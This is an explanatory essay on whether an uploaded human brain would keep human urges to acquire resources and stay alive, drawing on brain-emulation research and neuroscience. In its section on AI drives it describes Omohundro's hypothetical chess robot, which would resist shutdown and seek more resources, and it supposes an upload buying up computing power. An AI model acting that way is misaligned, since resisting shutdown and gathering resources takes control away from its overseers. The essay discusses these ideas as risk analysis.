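# Would an uploaded human mind keep human drives for resources and survival?

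## What does it mean to run a human mind on a computer, and what is a drive?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a particular brain into software that works enough like the brain to behave as it would. Copying a person's brain would produce an uploaded mind, or upload, with that person's memories, skills and character, running on a computer. Nobody has made one yet. The idea interests neuroscientists, who would like a working model of the brain to experiment on. It also interests people who worry about advanced AI, because an upload would be a kind of artificial intelligence that starts out with human motives. An upload could run faster than a living brain, and anyone who held the file could copy it. It might therefore become very powerful, so it matters what it would want.

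It isn't obvious that an upload would still want to stay alive and own things, as humans do. It wouldn't need food, and a backup would protect it from much of what kills people. But it would be a copy of a brain that had wanted both for decades, and even a mind without those wants might find money and continued existence useful. Going further requires some idea of what an emulation is and how close anyone is to making one, as well as care with the word "drive", which writers on the subject use for quite different things.

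### Copying a brain

The usual definition comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which describes scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it "will behave in essentially the same way as the original brain". The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets a new machine run an old machine's programs by imitating the old machine's low-level workings. In the report's terms, an emulation has to produce the same outward results through the same internal causes, while a simulation only has to produce the same results. The copy need not match the original exactly from moment to moment, since brains are noisy and small disturbances can grow, but it should stay within the range of what one would expect from the original.

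*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far less information than the brain that wrote it. The same presumably applies to motives, so a diary model could write well about envy without containing anything that works the way envy did in the diarist.

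Making an emulation would take roughly four steps.

1. Preserve. Technicians treat the brain with chemicals that fix its structure in place. With present methods this happens after death.
2. Scan. They cut the brain into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope or some other instrument fine enough to show single synapses, the junctions between neurons.
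3. Reconstruct. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice and works out which neurons connect to which, and people correct its mistakes. The scan also has to yield estimates of how each cell and synapse behaves, for instance whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours.
4. Run. A computer applies rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs, over and over, while a simulated body and surroundings supply sensations and react to movements.

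Zanichelli and colleagues would add a first step, recording the brain's activity while the person is alive. A wiring diagram leaves much uncertain about how the neurons fire, and recordings reduce that uncertainty.

Running a human mind on a computer does not require anyone to understand how the brain produces thought. A central hypothesis for Sandberg and Bostrom is that a list of the brain's low-level parts, plus the local rules by which they change, would be enough. Engineers would need to understand the brain well enough to know which data matter, but they would not need a theory of the mind. They could therefore copy a person's greed without knowing where in the brain it resides, and so without being able to remove it.

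Sandberg and Bostrom also describe levels of success in brain emulation. The lowest are an inventory of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines them. The next level is an emulation that shows basic brain activity, such as sleeping and waking states, followed by one that shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. After that comes an emulation of one individual, which keeps most of the original brain's memories and skills and whose activity resembles that brain's more than any other brain's. They list further levels, such as being conscious or being the same person, but mostly don't discuss them. A species-level emulation should have general human urges if it really shows the full range of human behaviour, but reproducing one person's particular balance of ambition, caution and generosity would require an individual-level emulation.

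### The state of the work in late 2026

Mapping of the human brain has barely begun. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, the largest piece mapped at the level of synapses was about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Storing a complete human map would take two zettabytes or more (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). Mapping costs have fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the roundworm *C. elegans* in the 1980s to around $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But a human brain has some 86 billion neurons, so even at $100 each, mapping them would cost more than eight trillion dollars, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Recording is further behind than mapping. No one has recorded the activity of more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once.

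In March 2026 Michael Andregg of Eon Systems, a small San Francisco company, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly (Andregg 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*). The claim attracted a lot of attention, and two days later the company published a longer and more careful technical account.

According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the virtual fly's brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from an existing map of an adult fly's brain. Each model neuron is very simple. It adds up the signals that reach it, slowly leaks charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The body is a physics model with 87 joints that another group had built. The brain and body models exchange information every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model updates, a handful of its output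 neurons send simple commands to the body, and the body's movement changes what the fly senses next. In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean virtual dust off itself, carries on, and eats.

Andregg put the fly's "behavior accuracy" at 91 percent, without explaining the measure, and was struck that so much came from the wiring alone. According to the technical account, however, the walking comes from separate controllers trained to imitate real flies, and the team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron steers the body. The visual system runs but hardly affects what the fly does. The model also largely lacks hunger, arousal, hormones and learning, so the best-known emulation to date has feeding behaviour without anything much like an appetite. A living fly responds to sugar differently when it has just eaten, whereas the virtual fly eats whenever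 sugar touches its taste neurons, however much it has already had.

Andregg calls Eon's system "a real uploaded animal". The neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault disagrees, at least about flies in general. In September 2026 a much fuller map came out, covering a male fly's entire central nervous system. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe it as the largest brain map yet. Enthusiasts soon posted videos of fly brains playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the ones whose code was available did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Eon's system does run the full loop, though the parts that handle sensation and movement are improvised. It might just reach the rung for basic brain activity on Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder. It is far from a copy of one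 particular fly, with that fly's habits and memories, and Andregg himself notes that it cannot form long-term memories.

A project that Stanford University announced in November 2026 is further from human uploading than it sounds. Its organisers plan to record about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on the results, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), a news report that also raises doubts about the plan's usefulness and feasibility. The scanners work from outside the skull. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) gives their spatial resolution as about a millimetre, and a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds about 120,000 neurons. The institute hopes to recover finer detail than the scanners can resolve by fitting a model to both the location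 and the timing of brain activity. This may work, but the model would still learn from many people at once to predict how brains respond, so it would be a simulation in the 2008 sense rather than a copy of a particular person.

### Urges, goals and "AI drives"

When people say they want something, they may mean an urge, a final goal or an instrumental goal. An urge is a felt motivation produced by the brain's own reward and emotion systems, like hunger or fear. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve something else. A father saving for his daughter's operation and a miser may behave identically for years, but money is an instrumental goal for the father and a final goal for the miser. Urges differ from both kinds of goal because they can work against a person's goals, as when someone on a diet feels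 the urge to eat and wishes it would go away.

In the literature on AI, "drive" has another meaning, which comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This definition does not require feelings. His standard example, in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play while switched off, so a capable enough robot would try to prevent people from switching it off. It would also try to get more resources to play with. It would do both without any fear of death, because they follow from its goal and its ability to plan.

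Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, accepts the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower can sometimes resist, like a craving. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) points out that people wouldn't normally say someone has a "drive" to fill in a tax return. Yet filing taxes is an instrumental goal that many people share, because not filing leads to trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

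The word "drive" can mean a felt urge or an instrumental goal, which is something pursued because it is useful for another end. For a chess robot, the ambiguity is mostly a matter of vocabulary, because the robot has only instrumental goals and readers can learn that "drive" refers to those. It is a bigger problem for an upload, which might have both an urge and an instrumental goal directed at the same thing, such as survival. Using one word for both would hide which of them is motivating the upload, so it is safer to use the separate terms "urge" and "instrumental goal".

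### Predicting what a digital mind would want

One of the two claims behind Bostrom's account of digital minds is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent system could care only about calculating the digits of pi. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely each one is. Human minds occupy a small part of that range. Bostrom's example is that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem about as different as two people can be, had nearly identical brains. An upload would start in the same small part of the range, but the thesis implies that making it more intelligent would not be enough to make it less greedy or kinder.

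The other claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, because these help achieve almost any final goal.

Although intelligence tells us little about final goals, Bostrom thinks there are at least three ways to predict what a digital mind would do. The first is design. If engineers have built a system that stably pursues some goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. The second is inheritance. A mind copied from a human may carry over that person's motives, because the copy includes the brain structures that produce them, and it may keep some of them even after its intelligence has been enhanced. The third is to look for convergent instrumental reasons, meaning reasons for action that many different final goals would share. These allow some predictions about an agent even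 when its final goals are unknown.

Unless someone edits an upload, we can predict little about its goals from design, because nobody chose what the original person wanted. We can still predict from inheritance and from convergent reasons. Predictions from convergent reasons improve as the mind is enhanced, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice which instrumental goals would serve it, while predictions from inheritance probably get worse. Bostrom warns that the agent's goals and values "could easily become corrupted in the uploading process", or later, while the upload is running or being enhanced. He does not estimate how likely this is, which depends on how people carry out the procedure.

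*Whole brain emulation*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, raises a similar worry about what happens after copying. It says inherited human motives might be an advantage over other forms of AI, whose goals may be unclear, but that these motives might not last in a "weird, alien digital environment". It adds that people can be selfish and cruel, so even perfect inheritance would not be entirely good.

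Andregg is much more hopeful. He expects a successful high-fidelity upload to be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions". In discussions of AI, alignment is the match between what a powerful agent tries to do and what some person or group wants, so the term means little unless we specify which person or group. Andregg means the person whose brain was copied. Even if he is right about that person, we still wouldn't know whether the upload would do what other people want.

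An upload might buy up computing power because it inherited the urge to acquire things, because it worked out that computing power is useful for whatever else it wants, or both. Its purchases alone wouldn't show which. An inherited urge depends on the copying having preserved whatever produces it in the brain, and it can persist long after the thing acquired has stopped being useful. A reasoned goal should fade if extra resources stop being worth acquiring, but it requires only a mind that can plan and wants something. It would therefore survive a poor copy of the brain's reward system, or an edit that removed the urge.

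## Why do people want to own more and stay alive?

Most people keep acquiring things long after they have enough to eat and a warm place to sleep. Bostrom attributes some of this to comfort and convenience, but much of it to social aims. People accumulate wealth, and show it off, to gain status, mates, friends and influence. Less commonly, they want it for altruistic projects or expensive private ones. Unlike hunger, which a person can satisfy by eating enough, the desire to be richer than the neighbours takes an amount of money that depends on how much the neighbours have.

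### How a means becomes an end

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet few people try to have as many as possible, and many who enjoy sex use contraception. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls offers an explanation in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (2023). He proposes that genes specify certain things as rewards, and that each reward is a goal for action. The same specification makes the animal work for the reward and produces an emotion when the reward arrives or fails to arrive. An ancestor who liked ripe fruit would have been better fed, and probably had more children, without knowing anything about energy or reproduction. Liking sweetness helped that ancestor's genes spread, but the ancestor sought sweetness as a final goal, not as a means to reproduction.

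Bostrom expects any evolved creature, even an alien, to have motives related to food, air, temperature, injury, predators and offspring. Members of a social species might also resent free-riders, feel loyal to their group and care about their reputation. Money is too recent for natural selection to have produced a desire for it. But according to Rolls, animals can learn to treat something as a reward when it regularly accompanies another reward, and money regularly accompanies most rewards. The desire for wealth therefore probably combines evolved desires for comfort and status with a learned attachment to whatever has satisfied them.

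Hoarding, on the other hand, does look evolutionarily old, since many rodents hoard food. Experience affects how much they do it. In *Glutamatergic neurons and GABAergic neurons of medial prefrontal cortex control hoarding-like behavior* (2023), Xiong, Wang and colleagues deprived month-old mice of food for 24 hours, three times, and weighed the pellets each mouse dragged from a tube into its box. A week after the fasting ended, 29 percent of the fasted mice were still hoarding substantially more than before. The group was small (about 17 animals), but the result suggests that early scarcity can leave a lasting habit in some individuals and not in others. It is harder to establish whether human acquisitiveness has the same origin, because the evolutionary account fits what people do but would also fit many other patterns of behavior.

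### From need to wanting

Hunger is the clearest case of a bodily need turning into a desire. *Neural Circuitry for Stress Information of Environmental and Internal Odor Worlds* describes how sensory systems in the hypothalamus (a small region at the base of the brain), the brainstem and the spinal cord continuously monitor the body's energy, salt, water and temperature. Animals eat when experimenters activate a group of hypothalamic cells called AgRP neurons, and lose nearly all appetite when experimenters silence or destroy them. According to *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa?*, activating these cells when no food is available puts the animal in a state it tries to avoid. Hunger therefore seems to work partly by being unpleasant.

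The hypothalamus also helps determine whether an animal attacks or defends itself. One group of its neurons drives mice to attack prey, and *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* cites evidence that these neurons do so partly by suppressing defensive responses. The brainstem contains circuits for freezing and flight, which can act before an animal has time to think.

A need still has to be directed at something in the world. In mice, this happens through dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain midbrain neurons release. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) traced the connection in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*. Activating the AgRP neurons roughly halved the rate of inhibitory signals reaching the dopamine neurons. This did not trigger dopamine release by itself, but it left the dopamine neurons readier to respond. The dopamine response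 to food was then much larger than usual, while the response to cocaine shrank. When the team switched off the dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food arrived, the mice ate less over the following half hour. Doing the same thing ten minutes after food arrived made no difference. Hunger in these mice is thus a fairly specific change in what the dopamine system responds to, and it depends on signals about the state of the body.

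Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that dopamine, popularly known as the pleasure chemical, produces wanting and not liking. Their evidence includes rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant regions. These rats never ate or pursued any reward on their own, but they licked their lips as normal rats do when experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths. Wanting can also appear where there is nothing to like. In another experiment, researchers stimulated rats' amygdalas whenever the rats met an electrified rod. The rats kept going back to touch the rod and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the shocks still hurt.

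Rolls holds that wanting and liking only seem separate, since on his theory one specification accounts for both. That may be true of how they arose, but the rats show that one can persist without the other. A person could therefore, in principle, go on wanting possessions that no longer give any pleasure.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary belongings engage the same system. In an exploratory brain-imaging experiment, *Neural correlates of overvaluation and the effort to save possessions*, people looked at their own items and other people's, then tapped to save items from the rubbish. On average, activity in the nucleus accumbens, a main target of dopamine neurons, was no higher for people's own things, but it was higher in those who later worked harder to save their own things (a correlation of about 0.45 on the left side). The result is modest, comes from one small task, and doesn't show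 which caused which.

The frontal cortex restrains these urges, or at least adjusts them to circumstances. This seems to take more than storing the rules, because people can apparently lose restraint and still be able to say why it would be a good idea. *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* explains that people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, can still describe social norms correctly. But they do badly when a choice that used to bring a reward stops doing so and they have to switch, even though they understand the task.

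### Collecting after brain damage

In *A neural basis for collecting behaviour in humans*, Anderson, Damasio and Damasio (2005) looked for the part of the brain that limits how much people acquire. They studied 86 people with damage confined to specific parts of the forebrain. None had a history of psychiatric illness or abnormal collecting before the damage. A close relative of each person answered a standard questionnaire about whether the person acquired things indiscriminately and had trouble throwing them away. The researchers then compared the answers with detailed three-dimensional MRI scans.

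Thirteen of the 86 patients had become abnormal collectors, who filled their homes with useless objects and continued despite obvious harm and other people's attempts to stop them. All thirteen had damage to the mesial frontal region, the inner surface of the frontal lobes where the two hemispheres face each other. They did no worse than the other patients on tests of memory or of executive functions such as planning, so general mental decline probably doesn't explain their collecting. Most of the deeper structures that drive rodents to acquire and keep objects were intact. Anderson and colleagues concluded that structures below the cortex predispose people to collect, and that the mesial frontal region normally adjusts this predisposition to the situation.

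This evidence is strongest on the location of the damage. The deep predisposition is more of an inference, since it rests largely on what those structures do in rodents, and nobody measured it in the patients. In mice, moreover, the frontal cortex can promote hoarding. When Xiong and colleagues raised the activity of excitatory neurons in the medial frontal cortex, mice that had not been hoarding began to hoard more, and when they lowered it, the hoarders hoarded less. In earlier experiments, mice with damage there also hoarded less. This may be because an animal needs some organisation to go somewhere, pick something up and bring it home. Alternatively, the human and mouse regions may not correspond closely. Either way, a region that is necessary for restraint in people may also contribute to acquiring things.

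The thirteen collectors also provide only limited evidence about greed. Someone who can't throw away old newspapers is not getting richer, and the study did not examine whether these people wanted more money or influence than before.

### Gambling and buying on dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Weintraub and Mamikonyan, 2019) describes a patient, "Ms. A", who allowed herself $40 on her occasional trips to a casino. She was conscientious and had no history of serious gambling. Some months after she started taking the agonist pramipexole, the trips became longer and more frequent. Over the next two years, as the dose rose, she gambled away a million dollars, part of it from the family business. She knew that it was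 wrong and could not stop. She was also eating large amounts of junk food without enjoying it. When her neurologist told her to stop taking the drug, the urges disappeared within about two weeks. A brief trial of another agonist brought back similar behaviour.

The same pattern holds in large groups. In the DOMINION study (Weintraub and colleagues, 2010), interviewers assessed 3,090 medicated patients in the United States and Canada for compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour and eating. At least one of the four affected 17.1 percent of patients on an agonist and 6.9 percent of those not on one. Compulsive buying affected 7.2 and 2.9 percent, and pathological gambling 3.5 and 1.6 percent, according to a conference report by the medical news outlet MDedge.

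DOMINION looked at each patient only once, so it couldn't rule out that the disease was responsible, or that doctors gave agonists to people who were already more impulsive. Later work makes both explanations less likely. *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (2013) compared 168 newly diagnosed, untreated patients with 143 healthy people and found hardly any difference. Symptoms of compulsive buying appeared in 3.0 percent of the patients and 2.1 percent of the healthy group, and gambling symptoms appeared in 1.2 and 0.7 percent.

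*Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol et al., 2018) followed 411 patients for up to five years. Among those who started without an impulse control disorder, an estimated 51.5 percent of agonist users developed one within five years, compared with 12.4 percent of those who never took an agonist. Only 55 of the 411 had never taken one, so the second figure could be anywhere from about 5 to 30 percent. But higher doses and longer treatment were each associated with more risk, and the disorders gradually cleared up after patients stopped taking agonists. DOMINION had found no effect of dose, perhaps because a single interview is a poor way to detect such an effect.

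Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment*, reviewed 349 studies and found reports of similar behaviour in people taking dopamine drugs for restless legs, pituitary disorders and psychosis, as well as Parkinson's. Research on the groups without Parkinson's is limited, and the review did not grade the quality of the studies it included. Across the Parkinson's studies, the median rate was 7.2 percent for compulsive shopping and 3.9 percent for gambling, though rates in individual studies ranged from under 1 to over 30 percent.

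None of these was a randomised trial, but the untreated patients, the recovery after stopping the drugs and the cases in other illnesses all suggest that the drugs were very probably the cause. A change in brain chemistry can give a careful person a ruinous urge to spend, even if the wiring stays largely the same. So it matters a good deal whether a brain emulation reproduces the chemistry as well as the connections.

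The drugs strengthened several unrelated appetites at once, so these effects don't show that dopamine is the chemical basis of greed. Ms. A had a stronger urge to gamble, which isn't the same as wanting to be rich, and she ended up bankrupt. Someone set on becoming rich would have stayed away from slot machines. The studies also cover only excessive behavior, so it's unclear how much of a normal person's interest in a pension or a promotion depends on the same receptors. A study of patients who received deep brain stimulation hints at what turning the system down would do. Stopping their agonists improved their compulsions but made them more apathetic, which looks like a loss of wanting in general, not just of wanting possessions.

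The drugs do not affect everyone in the same way. The patients most at risk tend to be younger and to seek novelty, and they more often have a personal or family history of gambling or alcohol problems. Weintraub and Mamikonyan cite an estimate that genetic differences account for 57 percent of the variation in who develops these behaviours after starting treatment.

### Not wanting to die

Part of what people call the fear of death is a set of reflexes that involve no thought of death. A swimmer who stays under too long feels a violent need for air because cells in the brainstem respond to carbon dioxide building up in the blood. This alarm relies at least partly on different circuits from the fear of things outside the body, so a person can lose that fear and keep the alarm. A rare disease destroyed the amygdala on both sides of the brain in a woman known as S.M., and she showed almost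 no fear of snakes, spiders or a haunted house. But in a 2013 study by Justin Feinstein and colleagues, she and two other people with similar damage all panicked when they inhaled air containing 35 percent carbon dioxide.

An animal or a two-year-old child can flee a predator without any idea that it will one day die. Most children grasp at around five to seven that death is permanent and comes to everyone. After that, a person can dread a death that is decades away, or lie awake over a medical test result while feeling physically well. This dread requires memory, imagination and a sense of oneself as lasting through time. It probably gets some of its force from the older alarm systems, since it can bring on the same racing heart. But unlike the need for air, it responds to beliefs, so a clear result on a second test can end it in a moment.

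People also want to stay alive because of what they are attached to. The philosopher Bernard Williams called a desire categorical if it doesn't depend on the assumption that one will be alive. Such a desire can give a person a reason to go on living, as when a novelist wants to finish a book or a father wants to see his daughter grow up. Both can want to survive without fearing death, because survival is an instrumental goal for them. Attachments can also lead people to risk their lives, as when a parent runs back into a burning house for a child.

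People form new attachments throughout life, sometimes predictably. Bostrom gives the example of people who may not yet care much for children but decide to have one, expecting to come to value that child for its own sake. He also thinks that humans usually value survival for its own sake. This seems right for most people, though it is hard to test because hardly anyone lacks both the reflexes and the attachments.

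### How much is enough?

People differ greatly in how much they want to own. About 2.5 percent have hoarding disorder, a lasting difficulty in parting with possessions regardless of their value, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Reduced resting-state functional connectivity between insula and inferior frontal gyrus*. *Overlapping Spectrum of Impulsivity and Compulsivity Across Psychiatric Disorders* notes that most of them see the behaviour as consistent with who they are, and those who acquire a great deal report relief and pleasure in it. Ms. A, by contrast, experienced her urges as alien and was glad to lose them. A person whose acquisitiveness feels like part of their character would have little reason to ask anyone to remove it.

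Hunger levels off because the body has ways of ending it, but nobody has found a hormone that limits the desire for money the way leptin limits appetite. AgRP neurons become less active after a meal, and leptin suppresses appetite over longer periods. Robinson and Berridge describe people born without leptin who constantly crave food despite being obese, and whose brains react strongly to the sight of food even when they have just eaten.

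Many people nevertheless say they would stop somewhere. In a 2022 study, Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno asked nearly 8,000 people in 33 countries to imagine their ideal life and choose a lottery prize to go with it, from $10,000 up to $100 billion. The odds of winning were the same for every prize. In most of the countries, a majority chose $10 million or less. Some people in every country chose the maximum, but they were always a minority. These choices were hypothetical, and most participants had never had anything like $10 million. People who do have that much may find that they want more.

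Some evidence supports that suspicion. Wang, Jetten and Steffens reported in 2020 that people of higher social class had a stronger desire for wealth and status than people of lower class. This could be because having more makes people want more, or because ambitious people tend to rise. Studies of income and happiness don't settle the question. Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found in 2023 that for most Americans happiness keeps rising with income, by roughly the same amount for each doubling, while for the least happy fifth or so it flattens at around $100,000. But they measured how people felt, and if wanting and liking really are separate, a person could stop getting happier from money and still pursue it.

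The desire for status has less of a natural limit than the desire for comfort. A second refrigerator adds little comfort, but a rank is only worth having while others are below it, and rivals can always catch up. People also enjoy approval for itself, which Steven Byrnes attributes to a brain signal he calls approval reward, and some are content with the good opinion of a few friends. For an upload, the wants of the particular person matter more than those of the average person. Bain and Bongiorno's results suggest that a randomly chosen person would probably have limited wants, but the first people to be uploaded are unlikely to be a random sample.

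## What would have to be copied for these urges to survive?

A map of someone's neurons and connections would look much the same whether the person had just eaten or had missed two meals. Most of the difference is chemical. Hormone levels in the blood change, some cells in the hypothalamus become more active, and dopamine neurons respond more readily to food. Software that reproduced only the map would have the circuits for hunger but not the signals that activate them. So whether human urges carry over depends on fidelity, meaning how closely an emulation reproduces the original brain, including its chemistry and the signals it receives from the body.

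### From wiring to chemistry

The brain's wiring and the strengths of its synapses probably hold most of what a person has learned to care about, such as a particular child or a savings balance. The rules by which synapses change determine whether the person can come to care about anything new, or lose interest in something that is no longer rewarding. Neuromodulators such as dopamine alter how strongly whole populations of neurons respond. Hormones and nerves from the body signal a need for food, water or air.

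In their 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which software could represent a brain. A level 4 model represents individual neurons that fire and synapses whose state changes with use. Level 5 adds ion channels, voltages and the current effect of neuromodulators on each cell. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals in each small compartment of a cell. The later levels add finer detail, from proteins down to quantum interactions at level 11. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants thought a human emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two suspected that early emulations would need elements of level 8 or 9.

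The step from level 4 to level 5 matters a great deal for urges. A level 4 copy could store how readily each neuron fired at the time of the scan. But it would have no variable for dopamine, so a missed meal or a dose of pramipexole couldn't change anything in it. Eon's virtual fruit fly, which is roughly a level 4 model, has no appetite.

Sandberg and Bostrom also gave informal estimates of how likely an emulation is to need various features beyond ordinary signalling between neurons.

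| Feature | Possible role in urges | Likelihood that an emulation needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromodulators and neurotransmitters not yet discovered | Mood, appetite, wanting | Very likely |
| Short-term changes in synapses | Moment-to-moment responses | Very likely |
| Spinal cord | Reflexes and learned control of the body | Likely |
| Chemicals that spread through the fluid between cells | Dopamine's effects beyond the synapse that released it | Somewhat likely |
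| The body's chemical environment | Hunger and thirst | Somewhat likely |
| Growth of new neurons and connections | New attachments over months and years | Somewhat likely |
| Glia, the brain cells that are not neurons | The chemistry around each neuron | Possible |

They thought it "probably crucial" to model how neuromodulators interact, and counted more than 200 of these chemicals. Some spread beyond the place where neurons release them. In simulations, other cells up to a fiftieth of a millimetre away could detect the dopamine from a single synapse, so a list of synapses wouldn't show every cell that receives it.

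The body's chemistry worried them less because it is simple compared with a brain. It involves perhaps 2,500 compounds, most of which take a second or more to change. They suggested that basic models of nutrients and hormones would be enough if anyone wanted the emulation to respond realistically to hunger and eating. On this approach, engineers can include appetite or leave it out.

Scanning preserved tissue records the brain's structure but not its activity, and it may miss chemicals that were diffusing between cells. Sandberg and Bostrom expected an upload to have amnesia for the period just before the scan, and it might also lose the person's mood or appetite from that time. Lasting motives should be more likely to survive, since people have recovered with their personalities intact after nearly drowning in cold water, even though their brain activity had temporarily stopped.

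Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still consider it unresolved which biological details an emulation needs. One of the scales they use to define an emulation covers neuromodulation. It ranges from models with none, to models with a single chemical such as dopamine, to models with several systems that influence one another. Most existing models leave neuromodulation out, and electron microscope scans show little about which transmitters a neuron uses or which receptors it has.

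Evidence that chemistry matters has grown since 2008. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, researchers used light to activate neurons and recorded how others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals often travelled differently from what the wiring diagram predicts, because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses. Some of these chemicals act within seconds. The worm has only about 300 neurons, but biologists have identified 461 pairings between its signalling peptides and their receptors.

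The right level of detail may also vary from one part of the brain to another. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who attended the 2007 workshop, offered this as a hunch in a 2014 interview, Muehlhauser's *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*. He pointed to an experimental prosthesis for the hippocampus, a region important for memory, which works with nothing finer than the timing of spikes. He said engineers can treat any piece of brain as a black box if they know which input and output signals are of interest. An engineer copying a computer chip, for example, can ignore the heat it gives off. But someone interested only in spikes might ignore dopamine in the same way.

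### Would a perfect copy have the same values?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that a perfect emulation of his brain would have his own values. He was replying to a comment on his essay *Four visions of Transformative AI success* from a reader who thought that love, care and family belong to the biological body and that digital minds would not keep them as values. Byrnes said that people who have lived all their lives with four paralysed limbs are "perfectly capable of love". He thought such a person would still love if their brain were replaced with a perfect emulation that had similar inputs and outputs.

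The reader disagreed, arguing that a living creature that needs comfort and could easily die has good reason to express love, because doing so moves others to look after it. A digital copy of the same brain would immediately have other concerns, such as getting a different body. The reader thought values come from brain, body and surroundings together. The same person would have different values living among cannibals than among Shakers, and a steady drip of cocaine would change a person's values even though the brain started out identical. This last example baffled Byrnes, since cocaine works by changing what the brain does. He said that throwing a car engine into the ocean would also change its torque, but that doesn't show that torque comes from something other than the engine.

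They were partly arguing about different claims. One is that an emulation's values would differ from the original's as soon as it started running. The other is that they would diverge later, as the emulation lived in new circumstances. For a perfect emulation, an initial difference is nearly impossible by definition. If a copy of a devoted father felt nothing on hearing his daughter's voice, it would not be a perfect copy. But this makes Byrnes right mainly because of how "perfect" is defined, and nobody is likely to build a perfect emulation.

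The reader's examples are about later change. Cocaine works in seconds and culture over years, but both act on a brain that already has values. Byrnes's thought experiment excludes such change by assuming that the emulation gets similar inputs, which a real upload might not get.

An upload's concerns could still change quickly while its final goals stayed the same. A man who learns that he can no longer starve or grow old might lose interest in his pension almost immediately. If he had saved only for a comfortable old age, he would have dropped an instrumental goal and kept the final goal of comfort. But if he also enjoyed watching the balance grow, he would have no reason to stop enjoying it.

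### Losing the body's signals

Spinal cord injury is a partial test of how much the body matters, since it leaves the brain intact but cuts off many of the body's signals to it. The psychologist William James proposed in the nineteenth century that emotions are sensations of bodily changes, such as a pounding heart. If he was right, losing those sensations should dull emotion. In 1966 George Hohmann interviewed 25 men with spinal cord injuries, who tended to report less fear, anger and sexual excitement than before. The drop was larger in men injured higher on the spinal cord, who could feel less of their bodies.

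Hohmann relied on the men's memories of how they used to feel, and later studies mostly didn't find the same loss. In 2002 Pilar Cobos and colleagues compared 19 patients with 19 uninjured people and found no general weakening of emotional experience. *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation*, a study of how breathing affects fear, describes the human results as mixed overall.

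Some studies do find differences. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses an experiment in which people with complete spinal injuries recognised emotions in faces normally but had difficulty judging their own emotional response to frightening or anger-provoking scenes. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* describes another study, which found that people with spinal injuries were more likely to work out what others feel by reasoning than by sharing the feeling.

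Evidence from facial paralysis supports a similar conclusion. People with Möbius syndrome, who cannot move their faces, have ordinary emotions and recognise other people's. *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion* concludes that feedback from the face and internal organs may intensify an emotion but doesn't seem necessary to produce it. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), Rolls raises a more basic objection to James. Even if fear were the sensation of running away, that wouldn't explain why people run from some things and not others.

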